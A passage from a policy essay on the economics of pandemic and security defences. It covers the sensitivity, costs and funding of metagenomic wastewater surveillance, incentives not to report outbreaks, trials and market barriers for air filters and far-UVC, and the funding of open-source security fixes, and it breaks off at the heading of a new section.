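The method's sensitivity depends on how many fragments the machine reads and what share of them comes from the pathogen. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated that share for 11 viruses. They compared sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each virus at the time, then calculated the share to expect when 1 per cent of the population catches a virus in a given week. For SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid, it was about one fragment in 4 million in the most sensitive study and one in 2.6 billion in the least sensitive. Stormwater in the sewers, the time sewage takes to reach the plant and laboratory methods probably all contribute to this gap. Differences in infection rates cannot explain it, because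 the model adjusts for them.

Suppose a laboratory raises the alarm once it has counted *K* reads from a virus. It sequences *n* reads a week, and *s* is the virus's share of reads when 1 per cent of people catch it in a week. Each week adds reads in proportion to that week's new infections, so the running total is proportional to the number of people infected so far. The percentage of the population infected by the time of the alarm is therefore

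*c* = *K* / (*n* × *s*).

Doubling the amount of sequencing halves the number of people infected before detection, and so does a laboratory method that doubles the virus's share of the sequenced material. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Cost Estimate* (2024) uses a slightly different model, in which people shed virus until they recover. In that model, a faster-growing epidemic requires more sequencing, because the average infected person has had less time to shed.

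These estimates assume CASPER's usual billion reads per sample and a threshold of 100 reads, which Grimm and colleagues use for their main estimates. With the share from the most sensitive study, a virus like SARS-CoV-2 would set off the alarm after infecting about 0.4 per cent of people, or 4,200 in a city of a million. With the share from the next most sensitive study, the figure rises to 1.7 per cent. With the lowest share, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so the virus could infect everyone without setting off the alarm.

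The threshold matters just as much. If ten reads were enough, the best figure would fall to about 0.04 per cent. Low thresholds suit sequences that are alarming on their own, such as those of a dangerous virus or an obviously engineered one. CASPER once found measles in the sewage of more than a million people when there was a single case, though SecureBio cautions that it doesn't know how many other cases CASPER missed.

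### What a programme would cost

Grimm and colleagues also estimated the yearly cost of monitoring one site well enough to catch a virus by the time it had infected 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent of people. The ranges reflect differences between studies.

| Type of virus and method | Detection at 1% infected | Detection at 0.01% infected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like norovirus, untargeted | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
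| Like SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2.0 million–over $1 billion |
| Like SARS-CoV-2, enriched | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

Norovirus is cheaper to find because it infects the gut and people excrete a lot of it. Catching a virus a hundred times earlier takes a hundred times as much sequencing. With the most sensitive study's methods, however, the cost of finding a SARS-CoV-2-like virus rises only about 14 times, because sequencing costs less per read on larger machines and some other costs stay the same.

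The enriched samples went through an extra step in which chemical probes pull out material from a chosen list of viruses. This makes detection much cheaper only for viruses on the list, and it may make unexpected ones harder to detect. The cheapest form of sequencing is therefore the least reliable for detecting unknown pathogens, which matter most here. The estimates are also uncertain because they rest on a few studies and on sequencing prices that have been falling.

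Several people have estimated the cost of a wider system. Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads SecureBio's detection work, put the price of catching a virus before it infects one person in 1,000 at about $10 million a year in a talk Kaufman published online. The think tank IFP proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year, and itemises $80 million of it:

- $44 million for swabs from international travellers at 20 airports, to detect a respiratory virus before it infects 0.015 per cent of air travellers.
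- $10 million for wastewater from aircraft at six airports, to detect a different set of pathogens before they infect 0.04 per cent of travellers.
- $26 million for sequencing respiratory samples in which standard tests found nothing.

These thresholds come from simulations and apply to travellers, who may catch a virus from abroad well before other people do. Sharma, Pannu and colleagues (2023) designed a more expensive system, Threat Net, that would sequence samples from patients in hospital emergency departments. They estimated that covering hospitals serving 30 per cent of the American population would cost $400 million to $800 million a year.

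Even the higher figures are small beside the cost of a pandemic. If IFP's system prevented $100 billion of damage in one pandemic, it would pay for itself even if that happened only once in a thousand years. A state with 2 per cent of the population that paid the whole bill and counted only the savings to its own residents would need such a success every 20 years to break even. Economic theory predicts this gap between the value to one buyer and the value to everyone, and the gap is large enough to stop a state from paying but not a national government.

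### Who pays now

The US government has spent more than IFP asks for, but mainly on other kinds of testing. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal year 2020 to 2025. That paid for some monitoring at 1,500 sites covering about 45 per cent of the population, as well as research and sampling at airports. Most of the money came from emergency funds. The total fell to about $155 million in 2026, and the president requested only $70 million for 2027, which would bring spending down to about 20 cents per American, from roughly a dollar a year between 2020 and 2025.

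Congress has been more willing to pay than the White House. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) credits an appropriations act signed in February with averting a crisis as one-off Covid money ran out. In March a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the PREDICT Act, which would give states and localities grants to improve their monitoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*. In April the American Society for Microbiology and other groups asked for at least $120 million for the national wastewater system, and ASM (2026) warned that the country could otherwise lose the system after 30 September. By late October Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, thought it clear that Congress would reject the administration's wider health cuts, as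 it had the year before, though rejecting them would not in itself determine how much goes to surveillance.

Less of this money goes to detecting unknown pathogens than the totals suggest, because most programmes use PCR to follow familiar diseases. IFP says that CDC funding is restricted to targeted tests. Adalja and colleagues point out that a local health department is likely to value monitoring for measles, while a federal biodefence programme will give more weight to rare and catastrophic threats. A measles warning helps the department's own residents, who may vaccinate their children in time, whereas much of the benefit of discovering a new virus would go to people elsewhere. Still, cuts to PCR monitoring would hurt metagenomic surveillance too, since both can use the same samples, couriers and trained staff.

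Philanthropists pay for much of the untargeted sequencing in the United States. The CASPER network's main supporters include Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, and Inkfish, with smaller contributions from universities and the National Science Foundation. By the end of 2025 CASPER had sampled sites serving 13 million people, about 4 per cent of Americans. Lungfish (2026), a research group that sends its results to health departments, sequences sewage every week from 30 sites in 11 states.

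SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. SecureBio will use it to cut the time between sample and result from 14 days to three, raise sequencing to 80 billion fragments a week and collect swabs in three more cities. Its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but the cost of consumables had kept it well below that, so a shortage of money was directly limiting detection. SecureBio says that robust protection for a whole country would take much more than this grant.

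Britain has gone further by building metagenomics into ordinary medical care. According to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report published in July, 18 National Health Service (NHS) sites were establishing services that sequence samples from patients with severe respiratory illness. The previous year's target was up to 30. Diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. Eight large hospital sites also send data to a national platform, mSCAPE, which is used to look for trends. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it received data from about 900 samples. A microbe suspected of causing the patient's illness was detected in more than 90 per cent of them.

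Patients benefit from a faster diagnosis even if no new virus ever appears, so the NHS has its own reason to pay, and the country gets early warning partly as a by-product. Britain's wastewater monitoring is more conventional, using targeted tests for 12 priority pathogens at 31 sites. In the coming year, the government plans to reach 30 hospital sites, with up to 20 operating all year, and to pilot wider sampling of wastewater and air.

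Surveillance elsewhere is uneven. Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's public health institute, monitors wastewater for specific viruses such as SARS-CoV-2 and influenza. The Gansu researchers combined targeted and untargeted sequencing, but studied only one province. Britain and Canada jointly fund a programme to strengthen surveillance in Africa, which makes sense because both would benefit from a warning wherever an outbreak began. These efforts are still far from the worldwide network the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed.

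*Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund for the United States. The fund would provide money for several years at a time, release more automatically in an emergency, and match what state and local governments spend on surveillance. Multiyear funding would address a problem Adalja and colleagues describe: expiring funds and annual grants make it hard to keep trained staff. Automatic release would avoid the weeks Congress might otherwise spend debating while infections multiplied.

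Matching grants are less clearly a solution. If Washington paid half, the state in the earlier example would still need a success every 40 years to break even. Matching could also direct money to places that can afford their half, leaving gaps in poorer states. The Belfer Center separately proposes legal requirements for coverage and speed of detection, which could prevent those gaps if Washington paid the full cost where necessary.

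### The penalty for reporting first

On 25 November 2021, scientists in South Africa announced that they had found the variant of SARS-CoV-2 later named Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa, just before the summer tourist season. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genomic sequencing. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken before the announcement, which showed that it had already reached Europe by then.

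Suppose an early warning saves the world $100 billion, and the country that gives it receives 1 per cent of that, or $1 billion. If the country also loses $2 billion in tourism and trade, it would have been better off keeping quiet. Other countries could repay the whole loss and still be far better off, but they have no obligation to do so. South Africa reported Omicron anyway, so the risk of such losses does not always keep scientists quiet. It may do more harm earlier, when a finance ministry decides whether to pay for sequencing, because a government can't be accused of hiding a virus if it never looked for one.

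Kaufman describes a similar problem at sewage treatment plants, which gain little from sharing samples and risk bad publicity. If the samples reveal a new virus, a city's water managers get no extra revenue and may have to answer calls from frightened residents.

Trade restrictions can be justified, particularly for animal diseases that spread through meat and livestock. The UK government's report lists as achievements for the year both its work to improve surveillance abroad and acting "swiftly" to restrict trade with countries that have outbreaks. Each policy may make sense on its own, but together they give trading partners a reason to want less surveillance.

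Governments are negotiating an international system in which countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens in return for benefits such as vaccines. This would make reporting more attractive, though vaccines that arrive months later would not make up for a lost tourist season. A country can also sample its own incoming travellers, which needs no cooperation from the country where an outbreak starts. CBS News reports that the CDC found new Covid variants in aircraft wastewater three weeks before they appeared in city sewage. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that metagenomic detection can depend less on who provides the sample than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. Aircraft wastewater also did well on this in early results, with human viruses making up a much larger share of sequencing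 reads than in city sewage. However, airport sampling cannot find a virus until an infected person boards a plane.

### A warning without a response

SecureBio says that detection is worthwhile only if it is fast enough to trigger an effective response. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that getting from a signal to action is a challenge for every metagenomic system in development or use. More sequencing would not fix the problems that Adalja and colleagues found. Some American programmes had no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak, and in some cases airport results did not routinely reach the nearest city.

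Delay can quickly cancel the advantage of a sensitive system. If infections double every three days, 100 infections on the day of sampling become about 2,500 after 14 days but only 200 after three. Cutting the wait for results from 14 days to three would therefore help about as much as doing 13 times as much sequencing. It would probably be much cheaper too, since SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from better transport, automation and data processing.

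Early detection works best when a remedy already exists. In 2013 Israel found poliovirus in its sewage before anyone was paralysed, and health workers responded by vaccinating children. There would be no vaccine for a new virus, and officials might hesitate to close schools because of a genetic sequence when nobody was visibly ill yet.

For some diseases, surveillance may also add little to what doctors would notice anyway. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) modelled three ways of detecting a new pathogen in a military population: symptom reports, wearable sensors and continuous environmental sampling. Environmental sampling was fastest for a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2. Its advantage shrank for diseases that spread very easily, developed quickly or caused symptoms in most people, since patients would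 soon turn up at clinics. Metagenomic surveillance is therefore most valuable against a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time, and an attacker might choose a virus for that trait.

Even a late warning of a virus like that helps. In *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats*, Bradshaw and Grimm (2024) doubt that anyone would find it early enough to stamp it out. But they argue that finding it after it had infected one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, would bring major benefits over not finding it at all. Scientists could start developing tests and vaccines, and people could start protecting themselves. SecureBio notes that once scientists know what to look for, PCR is the best way to test for it on a large scale.

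An early warning is more useful if the virus spreads slowly afterwards. The UK government aims to be able to develop vaccines within 100 days, or about 14 weeks, of identifying a threat. If surveillance found a virus after it had infected 0.4 per cent of people, and infections kept doubling every week, it would reach nearly everyone in about eight weeks. Finding it at 0.01 per cent would give about 13 weeks, which is still slightly too few, and a two-week wait for results would use up some of them. But if masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling time to two weeks, even detection at 0.4 per cent would leave about 16 weeks. These figures are rough, because real epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, and a vaccine takes time to manufacture and distribute. They still suggest that good detection would do little to help a country stop a pandemic if it had no way to slow transmission.

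## Cleaning indoor air

Cleaner air slows an epidemic even if nobody has identified the virus, and it doesn't require people to change their behaviour. Enough of it could give a country some of the weeks that early detection can't provide. The equipment is already on sale, but few buildings use it against infection. This may be because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Buyers may also doubt that it works, and trials in occupied buildings have given them some reason to.

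### How filters and ultraviolet light work

When people breathe, talk or cough, they release droplets that can carry viruses, and the smallest float for hours. Ventilation dilutes the droplets with outdoor air. In a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter, a fan pushes room air through a dense mat of fibres that traps them.

Ultraviolet light damages viruses in airborne droplets so that they can no longer infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at about 254 nanometres, which can injure skin and eyes, so installers enclose them or aim them above head height. Far-UVC lamps can shine directly into an occupied room because the outer layers of the skin and eyes absorb nearly all the light before it reaches dividing cells.

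Engineers compare these methods using equivalent air changes per hour. For a filter, this is the volume of clean air it delivers in an hour divided by the volume of the room. A unit that delivers 300 cubic metres an hour in a room of 60 cubic metres provides five. For a lamp, it is the number of changes of clean air per hour that would lower the level of live virus as fast as the lamp does.

One air change doesn't remove everything, because the clean air mixes with the old. In a well-mixed room it removes about 63 per cent of what was floating there. If an infected person stays in the room, the virus settles at a level that falls in proportion as the total number of air changes rises. When ventilation provides *V* changes an hour and a cleaner adds *E*, the cleaner therefore reduces the level by a fraction

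*E* / (*V* + *E*).

A room that already has two changes an hour needs six more to cut the virus in its air by 75 per cent.

Laboratory results for far-UVC far exceed that. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes an experiment in which lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. The CDC recommends at least five for workplaces, and American operating rooms need only 20. The two results fit the formula if the chamber already had about three changes an hour, since 184/187 is 98.4 per cent. The first 27 extra changes would then have removed 90 per cent of the bacteria, and the other 157 only about 8 per cent more. A real installation could therefore be much less powerful than the one in the chamber and still remove most of the virus from a room.

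The formula assumes that air mixes evenly, though. Two people talking face to face breathe each other's air before a filter or lamp can clean much of it. Air cleaning also does not stop viruses that spread by touch.

### Safety and ozone

HEPA filters have no harmful by-products. Their main drawbacks are noise and draughts, which lead people to turn them down or off.

According to *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026), research has found far-UVC safe for skin and eyes within regulatory exposure limits. High-power lamps also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. In *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?*, Kleinwaks (2024), who works on indoor air at the non-profit 1Day Sooner, calls this ozone probably the greatest safety concern and would like lamps to be sold with a device that removes it. The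 light might also react with some cleaning products, in which case staff would have to switch the lamps off until the fumes cleared.

Ventilation also removes ozone, and Kleinwaks recommends far-UVC only where ventilation is good. Cleaner air would help most in badly ventilated classrooms, but ozone would also build up most there. Early measurements in Danish nursing homes with far-UVC found too little ozone for the monitor to detect, but Kristensen and colleagues thought the question important enough to carry out a fuller study.

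### Trials in occupied buildings

The largest trial of filters in care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable filters or to continue as usual for one winter. Homes with filters had up to five in communal rooms and one in each of up to 16 bedrooms. Their residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections over the winter, compared with 1.04 in the other homes. After adjustment, the rate was 8 per cent lower with filters, but the data were consistent with anything from 36 per cent fewer infections to 33 per cent more. Staff sickness did not differ either.

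Alastair Hay, who led the trial, said in the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* that it clearly showed the filters do not prevent infections there. That claim is too strong, because the result can't rule out a reduction of a third. But care homes have little reason to buy the filters to prevent infection, and the university estimates that homes in England could save £30 million a year by not buying them for this purpose.

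The filters may have cleaned too little air. To limit noise and draughts, the researchers had staff run the bedroom units on their quietest setting, which delivered 60 cubic metres an hour. In a bedroom of 15 square metres with a ceiling 2.4 metres high, that is about 1.7 air changes an hour. Each communal unit delivered 160 cubic metres an hour, which is less than one air change an hour in a large lounge. Nobody measured whether the air became cleaner, so it is unclear whether the filters were too weak or the infections spread by touch or at close range.

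Joseph Allen, a Harvard air-quality scientist, raised another possible explanation in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* (2026), saying it was unclear how often the filters were on. Rees, Kipping and colleagues write in *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters* (2026) that poor use is an unlikely explanation because staff reported very high compliance in daily checks. But no researchers visited to confirm this, and one staff member described night cleaners accidentally switching units to sleep mode while wiping the touchscreens.

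Ultraviolet light has done little better in randomised trials. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet units in the communal areas of four Australian nursing homes. They divided each home into two zones and alternated six-week periods with the units on and off. Infections were 9 per cent lower with the units on, which was not statistically significant. A second analysis, added after they extended the trial, found a significant reduction of about 12 per cent. The main result deserves more weight because they chose that measure in advance. They also designed the trial to detect a 50 per cent reduction, so it was poorly suited to detecting a small one. The bedrooms had no units, and residents could move freely between zones. Michael Klompas, a Harvard medical researcher quoted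 by Facilities Dive, concluded that the evidence so far shows "a limited impact on preventing infections".

Kristensen and colleagues reported much larger effects from far-UVC, but their study was not randomised. They compared ten Danish nursing homes with two that had lamps. In the home with lamps only in its common rooms, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88 per cent lower. In the home that also had them in bedrooms, the rate was only 31 per cent lower, and the data were also consistent with no effect. If the lamps were responsible, more of them should have helped at least as much. The first home had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while the second cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary infections, which cleaner air would do little to prevent. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes the lamps. The researchers call their results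 preliminary and want a randomised trial.

Such a trial already exists in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia. Its protocol, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, assigns some groups of nursing-home residents far-UVC lamps in their common areas and others identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. Neither residents nor staff know which lamps they have, an advantage over all the studies above. Researchers will compare infections over three years, and the provincial funder Research Nova Scotia (2023) has added $1.1 million in funding. In France, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans for another randomised trial of such devices in nursing homes.

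Nursing homes are convenient for research because residents spend most of their time in one building. In an office, even a large benefit could be hard to detect. If workers catch a fifth of their infections at work and cleaner air prevents half of those, their total infections would fall by 10 per cent, which researchers could easily mistake for the effect of a mild winter. Kleinwaks suggests installing air-cleaning equipment in every non-residential building in a college town, so that people would breathe cleaner air in most of the places they go.

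### The owner's decision

Suppose that air-cleaning equipment for a building costs 10,000 a year and prevents 50,000 of harm. The owner gains 7,500 of that through fewer sick days and perhaps higher rent. The rest goes to visitors, workers' families and everyone they would have infected. Society would be 40,000 better off with the equipment, but the owner doesn't buy it because they would lose 2,500. A subsidy of just over 2,500 a year would make it profitable for the owner.

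Doubt about whether the equipment works increases the subsidy needed to persuade the owner to buy it. If the owner thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that it works, the expected private benefit falls to 3,750 and the subsidy has to exceed 6,250. The purchase would still be worthwhile for society, because the total expected benefit would be 25,000. But if the chance were below 20 per cent, the total expected benefit would be less than the cost, and a subsidy would waste money.

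Good trials are therefore valuable. If a trial convinced the owners of 10,000 such buildings that the equipment works, each building would need 3,750 less in subsidy, saving 37.5 million a year. If the trial showed that the equipment doesn't work, the government could drop the subsidy. But no manufacturer wants to pay for a trial because, according to Works in Progress, its competitors would free ride on a good result. Companies can also sell far-UVC lamps without proving that they prevent disease, because the lamps don't need approval from a medical regulator.

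Care homes might need more help than the example suggests. Rees, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, interviewed staff, residents and relatives from the English trial. Staff thought few homes could afford filters without a grant, even if the filters worked, and some also worried about running costs. Each unit cost about £260, plus about £55 for electricity and £62 for a replacement filter each year. A home with 21 units, the most the trial provided, would pay £5,460 for the units and roughly £12,300 to run them for five years. A grant that covered only the purchase would leave the home to pay more than two-thirds of the five-year cost.

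Some staff hoped that clean air would attract new residents, which would have raised the owner's share of the benefit, but most relatives cared more about the overall quality of care.

### Why far-UVC is rare

Kleinwaks describes a market in which each party waits for another to move first. Businesses want a cost-benefit analysis before they install lamps, but nobody can produce a good one without evidence from real buildings. Government offices have told Kleinwaks's organisation that they want more excitement from private buyers before they fund research. Private buyers would feel safer if the government funded research and set a standard.

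Many far-UVC companies were also close to failure as of 2024, and a supplier might go out of business before researchers had money and ethical approval for a study. Most companies required a consultation and often sent someone to install the lamp, which made it hard for a curious buyer to try one. One industry sales representative feared that a large but loosely controlled study would find no effect and put off investors.

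Buyers also can't see far-UVC working. With a cheap particle counter, they can watch a filter remove dust and smoke within minutes, but a lamp leaves those particles in the air. Filters are more common partly because they benefit their owner even when nobody is ill. Ionisers sell well too, although some produce ozone and the evidence for them is mixed. Kleinwaks thinks this is because customers see them as all-purpose air cleaners. A product may therefore sell despite weak evidence if buyers expect to benefit from it personally.

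Matthew Dahlhausen, a mechanical engineer who replied to Kleinwaks, thinks far-UVC gets too much attention. Dahlhausen belongs to ASHRAE, the American engineering society that sets widely used standards for heating and ventilation. Its Standard 241, on controlling infectious aerosols, is meant to reduce the risk of transmission without favouring any one technology. Dahlhausen says filtration is usually cheaper and easier to maintain for the same level of protection, while ultraviolet light suits special cases such as healthcare rooms that need a lot of clean air. Dahlhausen would therefore promote the standard, which local authorities could write into their building codes. Kleinwaks also praises the standard and says the aim is clean air, whatever the technology.

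They differ more over why buildings lack the equipment. Dahlhausen suspects that a typical grocery store doesn't have it because its managers don't know they should. Another reader replied that the store would bear all the cost and get little of the benefit, especially if its workers have no paid sick leave. An information campaign would help if the problem is ignorance, but not if it is incentives, in which case the store would need a subsidy or a legal requirement.

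Some of the obstacles have since shrunk. By December 2025 anyone could buy the Aerolamp, a far-UVC lamp, for $500, and a dance organisation in which SecureBio's Jeff Kaufman takes part was using four. Kleinwaks endorses the lamp but discloses having worked for years with the people behind it. Dahlhausen said that month that far-UVC would spread if it became cheaper, but still preferred to push for Standard 241. The English trial, published in July 2026, weakened the case for quiet portable filters. It did not test the standard, because the researchers chose the filter settings partly for residents' comfort.

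Evidence and lower prices may still not be enough to get hospitals to clean their air. *Lighting The Way* (Huang, 2025) points out that they make little use of other decontamination technologies, such as ultraviolet robots and hydrogen peroxide vapour, despite strong evidence that these reduce contamination. Huang blames fragmented regulation, hesitant purchasing departments, complicated operation and a lack of lasting funding for installation and maintenance. More money would therefore solve only part of the problem. American hospitals already have a financial incentive to act, since Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays less to those that perform badly on infection control, but the programme doesn't help them choose or maintain equipment.

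### Intercept's 500 million dollars

In June 2026 a group of technology companies and philanthropists launched Intercept, a $500 million fund that aims to make colds and flu rare. Its main backers include the payments company Stripe, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Flu Lab, Patrick and John Collison, a dozen people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Bill Gates, according to Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections*. The fund's grants and investments will support two kinds of product.

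Intercept wants a preventative, such as a nasal spray or an injection, that works against many respiratory viruses, prevents more than 75 per cent of symptomatic infections and has a realistic prospect of reaching about 60 per cent of people. It also wants air cleaning that safely removes or inactivates more than 75 per cent of infectious aerosols, with a path to use in more than half of the indoor spaces that matter for transmission. Besides filters and far-UVC, Intercept is interested in antimicrobial vapours such as triethylene glycol, though it says that their continuous use needs more research.

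Intercept hopes to have results from mid-stage clinical trials of existing preventative candidates in three to four years, and expects the more ambitious products to take longer than five to seven years to reach the market. Many preventatives could therefore arrive after the adaptation buffer has closed, even if it lasts about five years, as the longer estimates suggest. Air-cleaning equipment already exists, so the remaining delays come from gathering evidence and installing the equipment.

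Intercept gives three reasons for weak demand, based on interviews with potential customers, suppliers and public health experts. People don't see indoor air as an urgent problem outside a pandemic. The effect of one installation on infections is hard to measure because people also catch infections elsewhere. Customers also struggle to judge the quality and safety of products, because there are too few experienced installers and no accepted tests for manufacturers' claims. Intercept's explanation is close to Kleinwaks's, but puts less emphasis on who captures the benefit.

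None of the three reasons is that customers lack money, although staff at the English care homes said they couldn't afford filters even if filters worked. Trials and product tests are still public goods, since everyone can use the results, so it makes sense for a philanthropic fund to pay for them. Intercept plans to produce evidence for air cleaning comparable to that from the final stage of a drug trial.

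Intercept has set up a board of potential customers to show suppliers that buyers exist. It includes Stripe, Anthropic, Meta, JP Morgan and Mastercard, as well as BXP and Kilroy, which own large office portfolios. These are plausible early buyers because it is expensive when a well-paid employee misses a day of work, so they capture an unusually large share of the benefit of cleaner air. Their purchases could help lower prices for everyone. But their offices may already have better air than most buildings, and none of them runs schools, buses or nursing homes.

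The fund is far too small to pay for coverage. All of its money could buy a million lamps at the Aerolamp's price, with nothing left for installation, trials or preventatives. Intercept expects widespread use to come from policies that require air cleaning where transmission is high.

The US government also funds research on indoor air through the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), whose BREATHE programme began in 2024. It combines sensors that detect pathogens in a building's air, software that estimates the risk of infection, and controls that respond with more ventilation, filtration or disinfection. Such sensors could show an owner that a lamp is working, which particle counters can't do. A building could also run its equipment harder only when there was a virus in the air, saving energy and reducing noise. Like Intercept, however, BREATHE develops and tests technology,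 so somebody else would have to pay to install it widely.

### How much coverage would be enough

Intercept's targets make it possible to estimate what the two products could achieve together. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and an epidemic shrinks once it falls below 1. Take a virus that starts at 3. A preventative that works 75 per cent of the time and reaches 60 per cent of people lowers the number to

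3 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.60) = 1.65.

Air cleaning that cuts transmission by 75 per cent in half of all settings lowers it further, to

1.65 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.50) ≈ 1.03.

That is just above 1, the level below which the epidemic would start to decline. Slightly more coverage, or a slightly less contagious virus, would push it below 1.

The calculation assumes that people mix at random, that the two products work independently, and that half of the settings account for half of transmission. It also assumes that cutting airborne virus cuts transmission by the same proportion. If 40 per cent of infections happened by touch, at close range or in places where nobody would install the equipment, the final figure would be about 1.28. If owners equipped the busiest rooms first, so that half of the settings accounted for 70 per cent of transmission, it would be about 0.78. The preventative might also reduce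 transmission less than the calculation assumes, because Intercept's target is for infections with symptoms, and people without symptoms can still infect others.

A preventative might not be ready in time or might not work against an engineered virus. Air cleaning alone, at Intercept's targets, would lower the reproduction number from 3 to about 1.9. The equipment would have to cover 89 per cent of settings to bring the number below 1. Intercept calls full coverage extremely difficult and notes that only about 40 per cent of American commercial buildings have fire sprinklers.

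Much lower coverage could still allow more time to respond to a slower-spreading virus. In the earlier example, lengthening the epidemic's doubling time from one week to two left about 16 weeks to develop a vaccine, even after fairly late detection. If each infection takes five days to cause the next, this requires cutting the reproduction number by 22 per cent, from about 1.64 to 1.28. Equipment that reduced transmission by 75 per cent would need to cover only about 30 per cent of settings to achieve that.

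If the equipment cut transmission by only 25 per cent wherever it was installed, the same delay would require coverage of about 88 per cent. If the cut were 9 per cent, about what the English and Australian trials found for infections overall, even complete coverage would produce a much shorter delay. Those trials used modest equipment and covered only some of the rooms, so stronger systems may do better. But no randomised trial in an occupied building has yet shown a cut in infections close to 75 per cent.

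## Finding and fixing software flaws

One good software fix works for every copy of a program, whereas every building needs its own air filter. A fairly small budget could therefore protect millions of machines if spent on the right work. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, and companies now fund a great deal of searching. They fund much less of the checking and repair that must follow, at least in free software that volunteers maintain.

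### From discovery to release

People can find a flaw by reading the code, running automated tests that feed the program unusual input, or having an AI model analyse the code. Someone then has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it, judge how serious it is, and check whether anyone has already reported it. A programmer writes a fix, or patch, and tests that it removes the flaw without breaking something else. The developers then release a new version and tell users to install it.

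Who pays depends mainly on who owns the code.

| Step | A company's own product | An open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The company, sometimes through rewards to outsiders | AI companies, security firms, governments, independent researchers |
| Confirmation | The company | The finder, or the project's maintainers |
| Repair and testing | The company | The maintainers, sometimes with help from companies that use the code |
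| Release | The company | The maintainers, and firms that package the code for customers |

Many projects support several versions at once, and programmers may fix a flaw in the main code but not in the version people run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into these "backport gaps", which used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. That helps defenders, but it also helps intruders, who can see from the repaired code where the flaw was.

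Users also need to know which flaw a fix addresses. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that a hospital, its software supplier and its security contractor know they are discussing the same one. The US government pays for the catalogue, and the non-profit MITRE runs it. In April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and some board members set up a foundation to look for other sources of money. The catalogue survived, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 93,450 entries published in 2026 by early November. But as long as the catalogue depends on one funder, one missed renewal can endanger it.

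### Code that nearly everyone uses

Anyone may copy and adapt open-source software without paying. Companies build it into phones, banking systems and medical devices, while the people who maintain it are often volunteers or employees of small foundations.

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. The flaw had been in released versions for two years and could expose passwords and encryption keys. At the time OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Large technology companies had been free riding, though they could have afforded to contribute long before. After the disclosure they pledged nearly $4 million over three years for OpenSSL and similar projects.

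Permanent funders have since appeared. Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work at important open-source projects, began in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. Germany's federally funded Sovereign Tech Agency had invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects by late 2024. That averages about €380,000 per project, enough to employ a few programmers for about a year. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), published by OpenSSF, the foundation that hosts Alpha-Omega, argues that shared software needs sustained investment because individual fixes are only the beginning.

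OpenSSL now has paid staff, but its security team also has far more reports to assess. The team used to receive around nine reports and enquiries a month and was getting roughly 70 by August, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each takes three hours to assess, the monthly workload has grown from 27 hours to 210, which is more than one full-time job, not counting the time needed to write fixes.

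### The AI Cyber Challenge

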